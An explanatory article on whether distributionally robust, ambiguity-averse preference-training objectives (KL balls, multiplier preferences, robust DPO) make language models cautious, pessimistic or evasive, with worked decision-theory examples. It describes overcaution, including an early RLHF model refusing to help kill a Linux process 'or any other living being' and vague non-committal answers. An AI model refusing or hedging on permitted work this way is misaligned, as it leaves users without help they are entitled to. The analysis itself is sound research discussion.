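# Do worst-case training objectives make language models cautious, pessimistic or evasive?

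## What is an ambiguity-averse training objective, and what would count as a cautious, pessimistic or evasive model?

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, further training shapes how it answers people. Part of this training uses human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. The usual algorithm searches for the model that does best on average over all the comparisons, counting each equally. Some researchers now assume that the comparisons, or the scores derived from them, may be wrong to a limited extent, and they search for the model that does best under the most damaging errors within that limit.

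Economists call a decision maker ambiguity-averse if they value an option less because its probabilities are unknown. A training objective is ambiguity-averse if it gives a model a lower score for the same reason. An objective that guards against the worst case does not necessarily make a model too cautious, pessimistic or evasive, which are three different faults.

### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

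Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair coin, while ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates the difference with two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins 100 dollars if the colour matches. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from Urn II, whether the bet is on red or black.

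*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) shows that no single set of probabilities fits those choices. If the choices came from probabilities, preferring Urn II for red would mean that the probability of red in Urn I is below one half, and preferring Urn II for black would mean the same for black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half.

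The pattern breaks the statistician Leonard Savage's rules for rational choice, under which a person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing that these conflicted with the rules.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider how good their information is as well as what it indicates. In a simple rule that captures this, the player calculates the expected payoff under the best estimate and under the worst distribution that still seems reasonable, then takes a weighted average, with more weight on the best estimate the more the player trusts it. Suppose the best estimate for Urn I is 50 red balls, but anything from 30 to 70 seems reasonable. A bet on red is then worth 50 dollars on the best estimate and 30 dollars at worst. With a weight of one quarter on the best estimate,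 it scores 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 30 = 35 dollars. The bet on black also scores 35 dollars, because the worst distribution changes with the bet and is 70 red balls for black. Either bet on Urn II scores 50 dollars.

Not everyone chooses this way. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three outcomes, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities. On average, the participants were mildly averse to ambiguity. A model that includes attitudes to ambiguity better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of them, and a model with one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8 percent. A strongly ambiguity-averse training objective therefore cannot be justified as a copy of a typical human attitude. The justification presumably has to come from how wrong the training data might be.

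### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A worst case needs limits, because without them anything could go wrong. One common limit uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from a distribution Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the expected log-likelihood ratio between P and Q when P is the true distribution. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and it equals zero only when P and Q are the same.

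If half the balls in urn Q are red and 30 percent of the balls in urn P are red, the divergence of P from Q is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.082 nats. For an urn with no red balls, the divergence from Q is 0.693 nats. The measure is not symmetric, and exchanging P and Q in the first case gives 0.087 nats.

A decision maker can pick a reference model, which is a best-guess distribution that they do not fully trust, and consider every distribution within a divergence η of it. This set is called a KL ball of radius η. Around the half-red urn, a radius of about 0.082 nats gives the range of 30 to 70 red balls that the player thought reasonable. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, every distribution that allows the event is infinitely far away. The worst case within the ball can therefore make bad events more frequent if the reference model gives them some probability,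 but it cannot include events that the reference model rules out.

### Preference training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Preference training deals with qualities like tone and helpfulness, which people recognise but find hard to specify.

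The raw material is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assigns every reply a reward $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers one reply to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

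where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reply to a prompt changes nothing.

Developers then train a network, the reward model, to predict these scores. They minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score well:

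$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, the language model viewed as a probability distribution over replies. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents learning from preferences as these two steps, first fitting a reward model and then training the policy with the penalty.

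The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Lambert describes how, with too much optimisation, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the replies peaks and then declines.

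The best policy under this objective gives each reply $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives two replies equal probability and one has a reward one point higher, the best policy favours that reply by 73 to 27 when β is 1, and by 88 to 12 when β is 0.5.

Two uses of KL divergence are easy to confuse. The KL penalty in RLHF discourages the policy from moving far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while a KL ball limits how far the worst-case distribution can be from the best-guess distribution. The term "reference model" adds to the confusion, because engineers use it for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and economists use it for a best-guess distribution over events.

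Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

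Before training, the policy equals the reference policy and the loss on every comparison is ln 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely and the rejected reply a tenth as likely, the loss on that comparison falls to 0.489. For an annotator who judged the same pair the opposite way, the loss rises to 0.950.

### The average and the worst case

Write $\ell(z;\pi)$ for the loss of policy π on one case $z$, and $P_0$ for the distribution that produced the training data. The ordinary objective and the worst-case one are then

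$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_0}\big[\ell(z;\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\;\max_{P:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P_0)\le\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\pi)\big]$$

The general name for the second is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It is as if an adversary sees the policy and then picks the most damaging distribution in the ball. When the radius is zero, the adversary has no choice, and the objective is the ordinary one.

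If 90 percent of annotators prefer the first reply in the disputed pair and 10 percent prefer the second, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.489 + 0.1 × 0.950 = 0.535. An adversary with a radius of about 0.154 nats can raise the share who prefer the second reply from 10 to 30 percent, which raises the loss to 0.627. Ordinary training tries to minimize the first loss and robust training the second, and the best policy for one may not be the best for the other.

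A worst-case objective has no definite meaning until the designer decides what the adversary may change. One option is the preference data, which Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They treat a prompt, two replies and the label marking the winner as a single case, so the adversary can shift which questions people ask, which replies are compared and which reply wins. They want to account for users whose region, background or period differs from that of the annotators. One of their robust versions of DPO uses a KL ball to limit how far the adversary can shift the data.

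Another option is to leave the data alone and let the adversary alter the reward scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score of a reply with a distribution $p$ of possible scores, which might come from several reward models that disagree. The policy then trains on

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\inf_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q\,\|\,p(r\mid x,y)\big)\right\}$$

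in place of the ordinary reward. This adversary has no fixed radius but pays a price θ for every nat. Economists speak of constraint preferences where there is a radius and multiplier preferences where there is a price. Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to the β of the RLHF penalty for simplicity, and they add that the two need not coincide.

### Three traits

Suppose a user asks a model whether to upgrade a database tonight. Five out of 100 past upgrades of the same kind failed. A full upgrade saves 40 hours if it succeeds and loses 100 hours if it fails, so it saves 33 hours on average. A partial upgrade saves 20 hours and cannot fail.

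A *cautious* model gives up expected value for less variable outcomes or smaller interventions. It might reply: "The risk of failure is about 5 percent and the full upgrade saves more on average, but I would do the partial one." This reply gives the right probability and a direct answer, but the partial upgrade saves 13 fewer hours on average.

A *pessimistic* model states, or acts on, probabilities of bad outcomes that are higher than the evidence supports. An example is the reply "The full upgrade has about a 10 percent chance of failing. It is still the better option, so go ahead." This reply gives twice the actual failure rate but still recommends the bolder option, which would save 26 hours on average even if the failure rate were 10 percent.

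An *evasive* model refuses or gives a non-committal answer when a direct one would serve better: "Upgrades have benefits and risks, and the right choice depends on your circumstances. You may wish to consult a specialist." This answer doesn't inflate any probability or favor the safer option, because it doesn't choose an option at all. A model is not evasive if it declines to help with a poisoning or admits ignorance where the evidence is missing, because a direct answer would not serve better in those cases.

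Different traits can also lead to the same recommendation. A model that puts the failure rate at 30 percent will recommend the partial upgrade because, at that rate, the full one loses 2 hours on average. The recommendation alone doesn't distinguish this model from the cautious one. Ellsberg met the same difficulty with people. He described the typical urn player as conservative rather than pessimistic, because the player "does not actually expect the worst" but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies. It helps to ask a language model for its probability as well as its recommendation, though the model may not base its choice on the probability it states.

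Avoiding ambiguity is also not quite the same as caution. Ellsberg pointed out that the rule for the urns can favour a familiar option with a high but known risk over an unfamiliar one, so the ambiguity-averse choice may well have the more variable outcome.

Models trained without a worst-case objective have given evasive replies. Lambert reproduces an exchange typical of early RLHF models, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a program) and the model refuses to help harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the model in deployment also shaped them. An evasive reply from a robustly trained model is therefore weak evidence against robust training, unless a model trained on the same data with the ordinary objective answers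 better.

### The objective, the best behaviour and the model that results

How the objective weighs cases is a separate question from how the model replies. In the example of the disputed pair, the adversary raised the dissenters' weight from 10 to 30 percent, but that change does not show whether any reply is cautious, pessimistic or evasive.

The optimal behaviour under the objective depends on the available replies, the annotators' judgements of them, β and the reference policy. Extra weight on disputed comparisons favours whichever kind of reply, hedged or plain, the annotators in those comparisons preferred.

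The training objective alone doesn't determine what dispositions a model carries into new situations. Training takes a limited number of steps on limited data, so it only approximates the optimal policy, and Lambert notes that finished models vary around the goals their developers set. Even a model that gives the optimal reply to every training prompt might have learned either a general habit of assuming the worst or only a good sense of what annotators like. The difference would show on prompts unlike those in training.

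Hahami and colleagues use "pessimism" to mean lowering the reward of replies whose scores are uncertain. A model trained on the lowered scores may or may not overstate dangers to its users. In the urn example, the developer is the player and the policy is the bet. The developer distrusts the data and picks a policy that performs well even if the data are somewhat wrong. A bet on Urn II has no attitude to ambiguity, but a language model makes choices, and whether those choices reflect the developer's attitude is an empirical question.

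## How do a KL ball and a multiplier change a decision?

A worst-case objective can restrain its adversary with either a radius that limits the KL divergence or a penalty per nat of divergence. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent worked out both versions in papers such as *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001) and in their 2008 book *Robustness*. They took the idea from robust control theory, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work acceptably even if the engineer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

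### Two values for the same bet

Write P for the reference model, Q for the distribution that the adversary picks, and u for the decision maker's utility. Under constraint preferences, an option is worth its lowest expected utility within the ball:

$$V_\eta=\min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[u]$$

Under multiplier preferences, the adversary can pick any distribution but pays for the distance:

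$$V_\theta=\min_{Q}\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]+\theta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

The adversary minimizes the total, and each nat of divergence from P adds θ to it, so a large θ keeps the adversary close to P. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes θ as the decision maker's degree of trust in the best guess, P. The decision maker also finds other distributions plausible, but less so the further they are from P.

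Take a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The reference model gives even odds, and to keep the arithmetic simple, utility equals the payout. Without an adversary the bet is worth 5. Now set θ at 5 and let the adversary choose the chance of heads, q. The divergence from even odds is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2, so the adversary looks for the lowest value of

$$10q+5\,\big[q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)+\ln 2\big]$$

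Cutting the chance of heads from 50 to 30 percent lowers the expected payout by 2 and adds 5 × 0.082 = 0.41 for the divergence, so the total falls from 5 to 3.41. The total is lowest, at 2.83, when the chance of heads is 11.9 percent. The expected payout is then 1.19, and the divergence of 0.328 nats adds 1.64. Lowering the chance further doesn't help the adversary, because the total rises to 2.97 at 5 percent and 3.47 at zero.

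A KL ball with a radius of 0.328 nats leads to the same distribution. The adversary faces no penalty inside the ball, so it goes to the edge, where the chance of heads is again 11.9 percent. But the bet is now worth only 1.19, because there is no penalty to add. If offered a sure payment of 2 instead, a player with multiplier preferences keeps the bet and a player with constraint preferences takes the 2, although they have the same worst case in mind.

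### Where the exponential weights come from

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive the worst-case distribution with ordinary calculus. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes s. The adversary minimises the total subject to the condition that the probabilities Q(s) sum to one. With a multiplier λ on that condition, the expression to minimise is

$$\sum_s Q(s)u(s)+\theta\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_s Q(s)-1\Big)$$

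Setting the derivative with respect to each Q(s) to zero gives

$$u(s)+\theta\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}+\theta+\lambda=0$$

The last two terms are the same for every outcome, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for Q(s), and choosing the scale that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives the worst-case distribution:

$$Q^*(s)=\frac{P(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\theta}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big]}$$

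To find the value, take the logarithm of Q\*(s)/P(s), multiply by θ and average over Q\*. The result is that θ D(Q\*‖P) equals −E[u] − θ ln E_P[e^{−u/θ}], where the first expectation is under Q\*. Adding the expected utility under Q\* cancels the first term and leaves

$$V_\theta=-\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big]$$

This is indeed the minimum. For any other distribution Q the total comes to V_θ + θ D(Q‖Q\*), and a divergence is never negative.

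In the coin bet, heads gets a weight of e^(−10/5) = 0.135 and tails a weight of 1, so the worst-case chance of heads is 0.135/1.135 = 0.119. The value is −5 ln(1.135/2) = 2.83. Every 5 units of extra utility divide an outcome's odds by e, or about 2.7. Heads pays 10 more than tails, so its odds fall from even to about 1 to 7.4.

The adversary multiplies the reference model by e^(−u/θ), which gives more weight to bad outcomes. The best policy in RLHF has the same form with the opposite sign. It multiplies the reference policy by e^(r/β), which gives more weight to replies with high rewards. The formula for the value also gives the adjusted reward that Hahami and colleagues use for training. If θ is 5 and a reply's score is equally likely to be 10 or 0, its adjusted reward is 2.83.

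The 11.9 percent is the worst-case chance of heads for a bet on heads, not the player's belief about the coin. As with Ellsberg's urns, the worst case changes with the bet, so for a bet on tails, tails has the 11.9 percent chance. Hansen and Sargent point out that worst-case probabilities depend on the utility function and the decision problem, and are not meant as confident beliefs. A player asked for the chance of heads can honestly answer one half.

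To an observer, though, the player may look like a pessimist. With multiplier preferences and θ at 5, the player prefers any sure payment above 2.83 to the bet, as would someone who thought the chance of heads was 28.3 percent and cared only about the average payoff. Strzalecki describes such a decision maker as pessimistic about the outcome and therefore cautious in choosing. An observer could distinguish the two by offering bets on both heads and tails.

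### From full trust to none

The table shows how the coin bet changes with θ. The last column gives the value under constraint preferences if the ball's radius equals the divergence in the same row.

| θ | Worst-case chance of heads | Divergence (nats) | Multiplier value | Constraint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 45.0% | 0.005 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 37.8% | 0.030 | 4.38 | 3.78 |
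| 5 | 11.9% | 0.328 | 2.83 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.653 | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.693 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 0.693 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 |

As θ goes to infinity, the penalty on any divergence from P grows without limit, and the value approaches ordinary expected utility. As θ goes to zero, the term for the worst outcome dominates the average of e^(−u/θ), and the value approaches the utility of the worst outcome that has nonzero probability under P. In that limit, it makes no difference whether that probability is one half or one in a million.

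A KL ball reaches the worst-case extreme at a finite radius. Making tails certain takes a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats from a fair coin, so at any radius above that the coin bet is worth 0, and enlarging the ball does not lower its value further.

### Turning a radius into a price

The multiplier is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable value changes when a constraint loosens slightly. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) uses it to connect the two criteria for plans over an infinite horizon, but the same argument applies to a single bet.

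For a fixed bet, the worst-case expected utility falls as the radius η grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, so its graph is a convex curve. The multiplier θ that gives the same worst-case distribution as a ball of radius η is the steepness of the curve at η. At a radius of 0.328 nats, the curve for the coin bet has a slope of −5, so widening the ball by 0.01 nats lowers the worst-case expected utility by about 0.05.

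The constraint value can also be calculated from the multiplier values V_θ. Hansen and colleagues show that, under a condition on the order of the moves, it is the maximum of V_θ − θη over θ. For the coin bet with radius η = 0.328, the maximum is 2.83 − 1.64 = 1.19, at θ = 5. By comparison, θ = 2 gives 0.72 and θ = 20 gives −2.17.

The same conversion works for a decision maker who chooses among many options. For every radius, there is a multiplier that gives the same decision and the same adversary's distribution as the KL ball. Going from a multiplier to a radius is harder, and Hansen and colleagues prove it on the condition that it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. A radius may match more than one multiplier, and a multiplier may match more than one radius.

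### The same choice from different rankings

The match between the KL ball and the multiplier holds for the solution of one problem, but not for every problem the decision maker might face. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, logarithmic utility and a fixed budget.

Suppose a player has 12 dollars to spend on tickets for a coin toss. A heads ticket costs 1 dollar and a tails ticket costs 4, and each pays 1 dollar if its side comes up. Utility is the natural logarithm of the payout. A player who trusts that the odds are even spends half the budget on each side and gets 6 heads tickets and 1.5 tails tickets. A player with multiplier preferences and θ = 1 makes the payouts more even by buying 4 heads tickets and 2 tails tickets, and so does a player with constraint preferences and a radius of 0.057 nats. For both players the worst-case chance of heads is one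 third, and a player who believed that was the actual chance would buy the same tickets.

Suppose someone offers the two ambiguity-averse players a sure 2.60 dollars for their tickets. The player with the KL ball values the tickets at a sure 2.52 dollars and sells them, while the player with the multiplier values them at 2.67 dollars and keeps them. This difference doesn't show up in what they bought, because a sure 2.60 dollars would have taken 2.6 tickets of each kind, which cost 13 dollars, more than the original budget.

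Hansen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The two decision makers' indifference curves touch without crossing at the plan they both choose. Their rankings differ away from that plan, and no single multiplier θ reproduces the whole ranking produced by a KL ball of a given radius.

This happens because the multiplier that matches a given ball depends on the stakes. If the prize for heads rises from 10 to 100 and the radius stays at 0.328, the adversary can still cut the chance of heads only to 11.9 percent. The bet is then worth 11.92, and the matching multiplier is 50. If the multiplier stays at 5 instead, the adversary can eliminate heads for a penalty of 5 × 0.693 = 3.47, so the bet is worth about 3.47 and no larger prize can make it worth more. A sure payment of 5 therefore beats the bet under multiplier preferences and loses to it under constraint preferences. With the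 smaller prize and a sure payment of 2, both results were reversed.

Unlike η, θ is measured in units of utility. Strzalecki proves that multiplying every utility by a constant leaves multiplier preferences unchanged only if θ is multiplied by the same constant. If a developer trains on adjusted rewards and switches to a reward model whose scores have twice the spread, keeping θ the same makes the training as averse to ambiguity as halving θ would have with the old model.

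A ball's effect also depends on whether it covers one bet or many. Two independent coin bets with θ = 5 are worth 2 × 2.83 = 5.66 under multiplier preferences, because the adversary faces the same penalty per nat on each. If a single ball of 0.328 nats covers both, the adversary has to divide the allowance and can lower each chance of heads only to about 22 percent. The pair is then worth 4.44, almost four times the 1.19 that a single bet is worth under the same ball. For plans that unfold over time, Hansen and colleagues have to track how much of the ball's allowance remains at each date. The multiplier problem is easier to solve because it doesn't require this. Strzalecki says this tractability is why applied work uses multiplier preferences.

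### The wider families

Constraint preferences are a special case of maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision maker ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. The theory doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set. A KL ball is one way to define the set, with the advantage that the decision maker has to choose only a centre and a radius.

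Multiplier preferences do not fit this rule, because the adversary can go anywhere at a cost. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found a family that contains both. Its members, called variational preferences, rank options by

$$V=\min_{Q}\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]+c(Q)\right\}$$

where c(Q) is the adversary's cost of choosing Q. The cost must be convex and must be zero for at least one distribution. Setting c to θ D(Q‖P) gives multiplier preferences. A cost of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility, and if the set contains only P, the result is ordinary expected utility.

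If two decision makers have the same utility function, the first is more averse to ambiguity when its adversary's cost function is lower than or equal to the second's for every distribution. More averse here means that the first prefers a sure payment whenever the second does. The converse also holds when utility has no upper or lower bound. With a KL ball, the cost is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it. With a multiplier, the cost is proportional to the KL divergence, so it is positive inside the ball, except at its center, and finite outside. Neither cost is lower everywhere, which is why the ranking of the coin bet against a sure payment could reverse when the prize grew. If one robust training method uses a ball and another uses a multiplier, it may therefore be that neither is "more conservative" in general.

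Under all variational preferences, adding a constant to every outcome raises the value by exactly that constant. If the original coin bet is changed to pay 2 more on each side, so that it pays 12 or 2, its value rises by 2, to 4.83 with θ = 5 and to 3.19 with the matching ball. The discount for ambiguity is therefore the same however well off the player is in utility terms. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) examines plans that extend over time, made by people who prefer plans that do better in every state, do not overturn their earlier plans, and like to hedge against ambiguity. It shows that, under its assumptions, such preferences must be variational and so have this property.

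A designer can also combine a limit with a penalty. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, propose "constrained multiplier" preferences for statisticians who trust some implications of a model and doubt the rest. The adversary incurs a penalty for divergence and cannot violate the trusted implications. If the player with θ = 5 is sure that the chance of heads is at least 30 percent, the adversary can lower it only to 30 percent. The coin bet is then worth 3.41 (an expected payoff of 3 plus a penalty of 0.41) instead of 2.83.

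### Doubting one model and doubting all of them

So far the player has had a single reference model. Often there are several, and then two doubts arise: which of them is right, and whether any of them is. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, keep these apart. They call the models that someone has proposed for a reason, such as the existing models of the climate, structured models. All other distributions are unstructured, and they serve only to represent the ways in which the structured models might be wrong. If M is the set of structured models, an option is worth

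$$V=\min_{Q}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]+\theta\min_{m\in M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,m)\Big\}$$

The adversary's penalty depends only on the distance to the nearest structured model, so moving among the structured models adds no penalty. The formula gives the same result as calculating the multiplier value for each structured model and taking the lowest. It reduces to multiplier preferences when there is only one structured model, and to maxmin expected utility over M when θ is infinite.

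Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 50 percent and another at 40 percent. A player who is sure that one of them is right, but doesn't know which, values the coin bet at 4, the lower of the two expected payouts. A player with θ = 5 who fears that both may be wrong values it at 2.12. With only the 50 percent expert, the first player would value the bet at 5 and the second at 2.83. Disagreement between the experts and fear of a shared error each lower the value, and a decision maker can respond to one without responding to the other.

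Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also distinguish what the decision maker thinks from what the decision maker does, a distinction that is easy to miss in a worst-case formula. The decision maker thinks one option is better than another only if it has the higher value under every structured model, so many pairs remain unranked. When the choice is between an uncertain option and a sure one, an assumption they call caution settles it. The decision maker takes the sure option unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every model. In the example, the coin bet is worth 2.83 on the first expert's model and 2.12 on the second's. Against a sure payment of 2.50, the player has no firm opinion and takes the payment by default. This preference for the safe option comes from the caution assumption, which someone could reject while accepting the rest of the theory.

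Hansen and Sargent describe a softer version, in which the decision maker starts with a weight on each model. The adversary is penalized at one rate for shifting the weights and at another for distorting the models. If the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to a single penalty on the joint distribution. They find this too restrictive for many problems, since a person has no general reason to distrust the weights and the models equally.

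The distinction affects what a robust reward protects against. Suppose a developer trains five reward models and treats their scores for a reply as the distribution of possible scores. The adversary in the formula of Hahami and colleagues can shift weight towards the lowest of the five scores but can't go below it, because putting any weight on a lower score would make the divergence infinite. The adjusted reward therefore reflects disagreement among the reward models. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, the adjusted reward will overrate them too, whatever the value of θ.

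## Can a fear of model error be told apart from ordinary risk aversion?

A player with multiplier preferences and θ = 5 values the coin bet at 2.83, although its average payout under the reference model is 5. The player may fear that the coin is biased, but someone certain that it is fair might also value the bet at 2.83 because they dislike variable payouts. Strzalecki worked out when choices can distinguish these two explanations.

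### Horse races and roulette wheels

Strzalecki uses a setting that goes back to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963), in which every option has two stages. The first is like a horse race whose odds nobody knows. The winner determines which roulette wheel to spin in the second stage, and the odds of each wheel are known. A bet on Ellsberg's Urn I depends only on the race, because the colour of the ball settles the prize. A bet on Urn II offers an even chance of the prize whoever wins the race, so it depends only on the wheel. The adversary can change the odds of the race but not those of a wheel.

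Strzalecki starts from Maccheroni and colleagues' conditions for variational preferences. Several are mild. The decision maker can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent and do not change abruptly when an option changes slightly. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and the decision maker prefers some options to others.

Two conditions matter more than the others. The first is that if two options are equally good, letting a fair coin choose between them is at least as good as either. With Urn I, for example, tossing a coin to choose between red and black gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The second applies when two options are each mixed, in the same proportion, with a wheel that is the same in every state. Replacing that wheel with another such wheel does not change which mixture is better.

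Strzalecki gets from variational to multiplier preferences by adding Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that result does not affect which option is better. If at least three separate events matter to the decision maker, the variational preferences that satisfy this principle are exactly the multiplier preferences (with infinitely many states, a technical condition is also needed). The choices then determine the reference model and, once the units of utility are fixed, θ. Although the principle has no obvious connection with KL divergence, it excludes every other cost function in the variational family.

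It also excludes the KL ball. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win under the reference model. Option A pays 4 if the first horse wins and 0 if the second wins. Option B pays 1.5 in both cases. If the third horse wins, A and B pay the same amount. A player with θ = 5 prefers A whatever that amount is. A player with a ball of 0.1 nats prefers B if the common payment is 1.5, because B pays 1.5 for certain and A is worth 1.12. If the common payment is 100, the same player prefers A, which is worth 15.49, to B, which is worth 15.08. The adversary then uses nearly all of its allowance to make the third horse less likely to win, and has little left to shift probability from the first horse to the second.

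### The same ranking from a curved utility

The multiplier value of an option is −θ ln E_P[e^(−u/θ)], which rises exactly when the average of −e^(−u/θ) rises. Multiplier preferences therefore rank bets on the race alone in the same order as expected utility under P with the more concave utility function −e^(−u/θ). In the coin bet with θ = 5, this function is −0.135 for heads and −1 for tails. The average is −0.568, which is also the function's value for a sure 2.83.

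The two players agree on every such bet, so these bets can't tell them apart. Strzalecki credits earlier versions of this observation to David Jacobson (1973) and Peter Whittle (1981), among others. They developed risk-sensitive control, in which an engineer trusts the model of the machine but judges a controller by the average of an exponential of its cost, which gives very costly runs much more weight. In *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) show that for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed shocks, the risk-sensitive controller and the robust one follow the same decision rule.

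Among variational preferences, only multiplier preferences produce this match. Strzalecki proves that no others rank race bets by the average of a transformed utility, whatever the transformation. Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys the sure-thing principle, which a player with a KL ball can violate, so bets on three horses could identify such a player without a roulette wheel.

The equivalence also applies to training language models. The adjusted reward that Hahami and colleagues calculate is the multiplier value of a distribution of scores. A developer who trusted that distribution completely, but disliked variable scores and had exponential utility, would calculate the same number for every reply. Training uses only that number, so the resulting model is the same whether the developer distrusts the distribution or dislikes variable scores.

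### What known odds add

Bets with known odds, such as bets on a wheel, can distinguish a fear of model error from risk aversion because the adversary cannot change those odds. Suppose one player would exchange a 100-dollar bet on Urn II, whose odds are known, for a sure 50 dollars, and the same bet on Urn I for a sure 40. This player is not averse to known risks, but the lower price for Urn I implies a θ of about 122, if one unit of utility is a dollar. Another player would exchange either bet for 40 dollars, and so is averse to risk but has no particular fear about Urn I. Both players price the Urn I bet at 40 dollars, so the experimenter needs the Urn II bet to tell them apart.

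Strzalecki proposes measuring θ from the prices of two bets. The price of a bet with known odds gives the curvature of the utility function, and the lower price of a bet with unknown odds then gives θ. Strzalecki also proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require objectively known odds. It uses two sources of uncertainty whose odds are both a matter of opinion, where the decision maker is more averse to one source than to the other.

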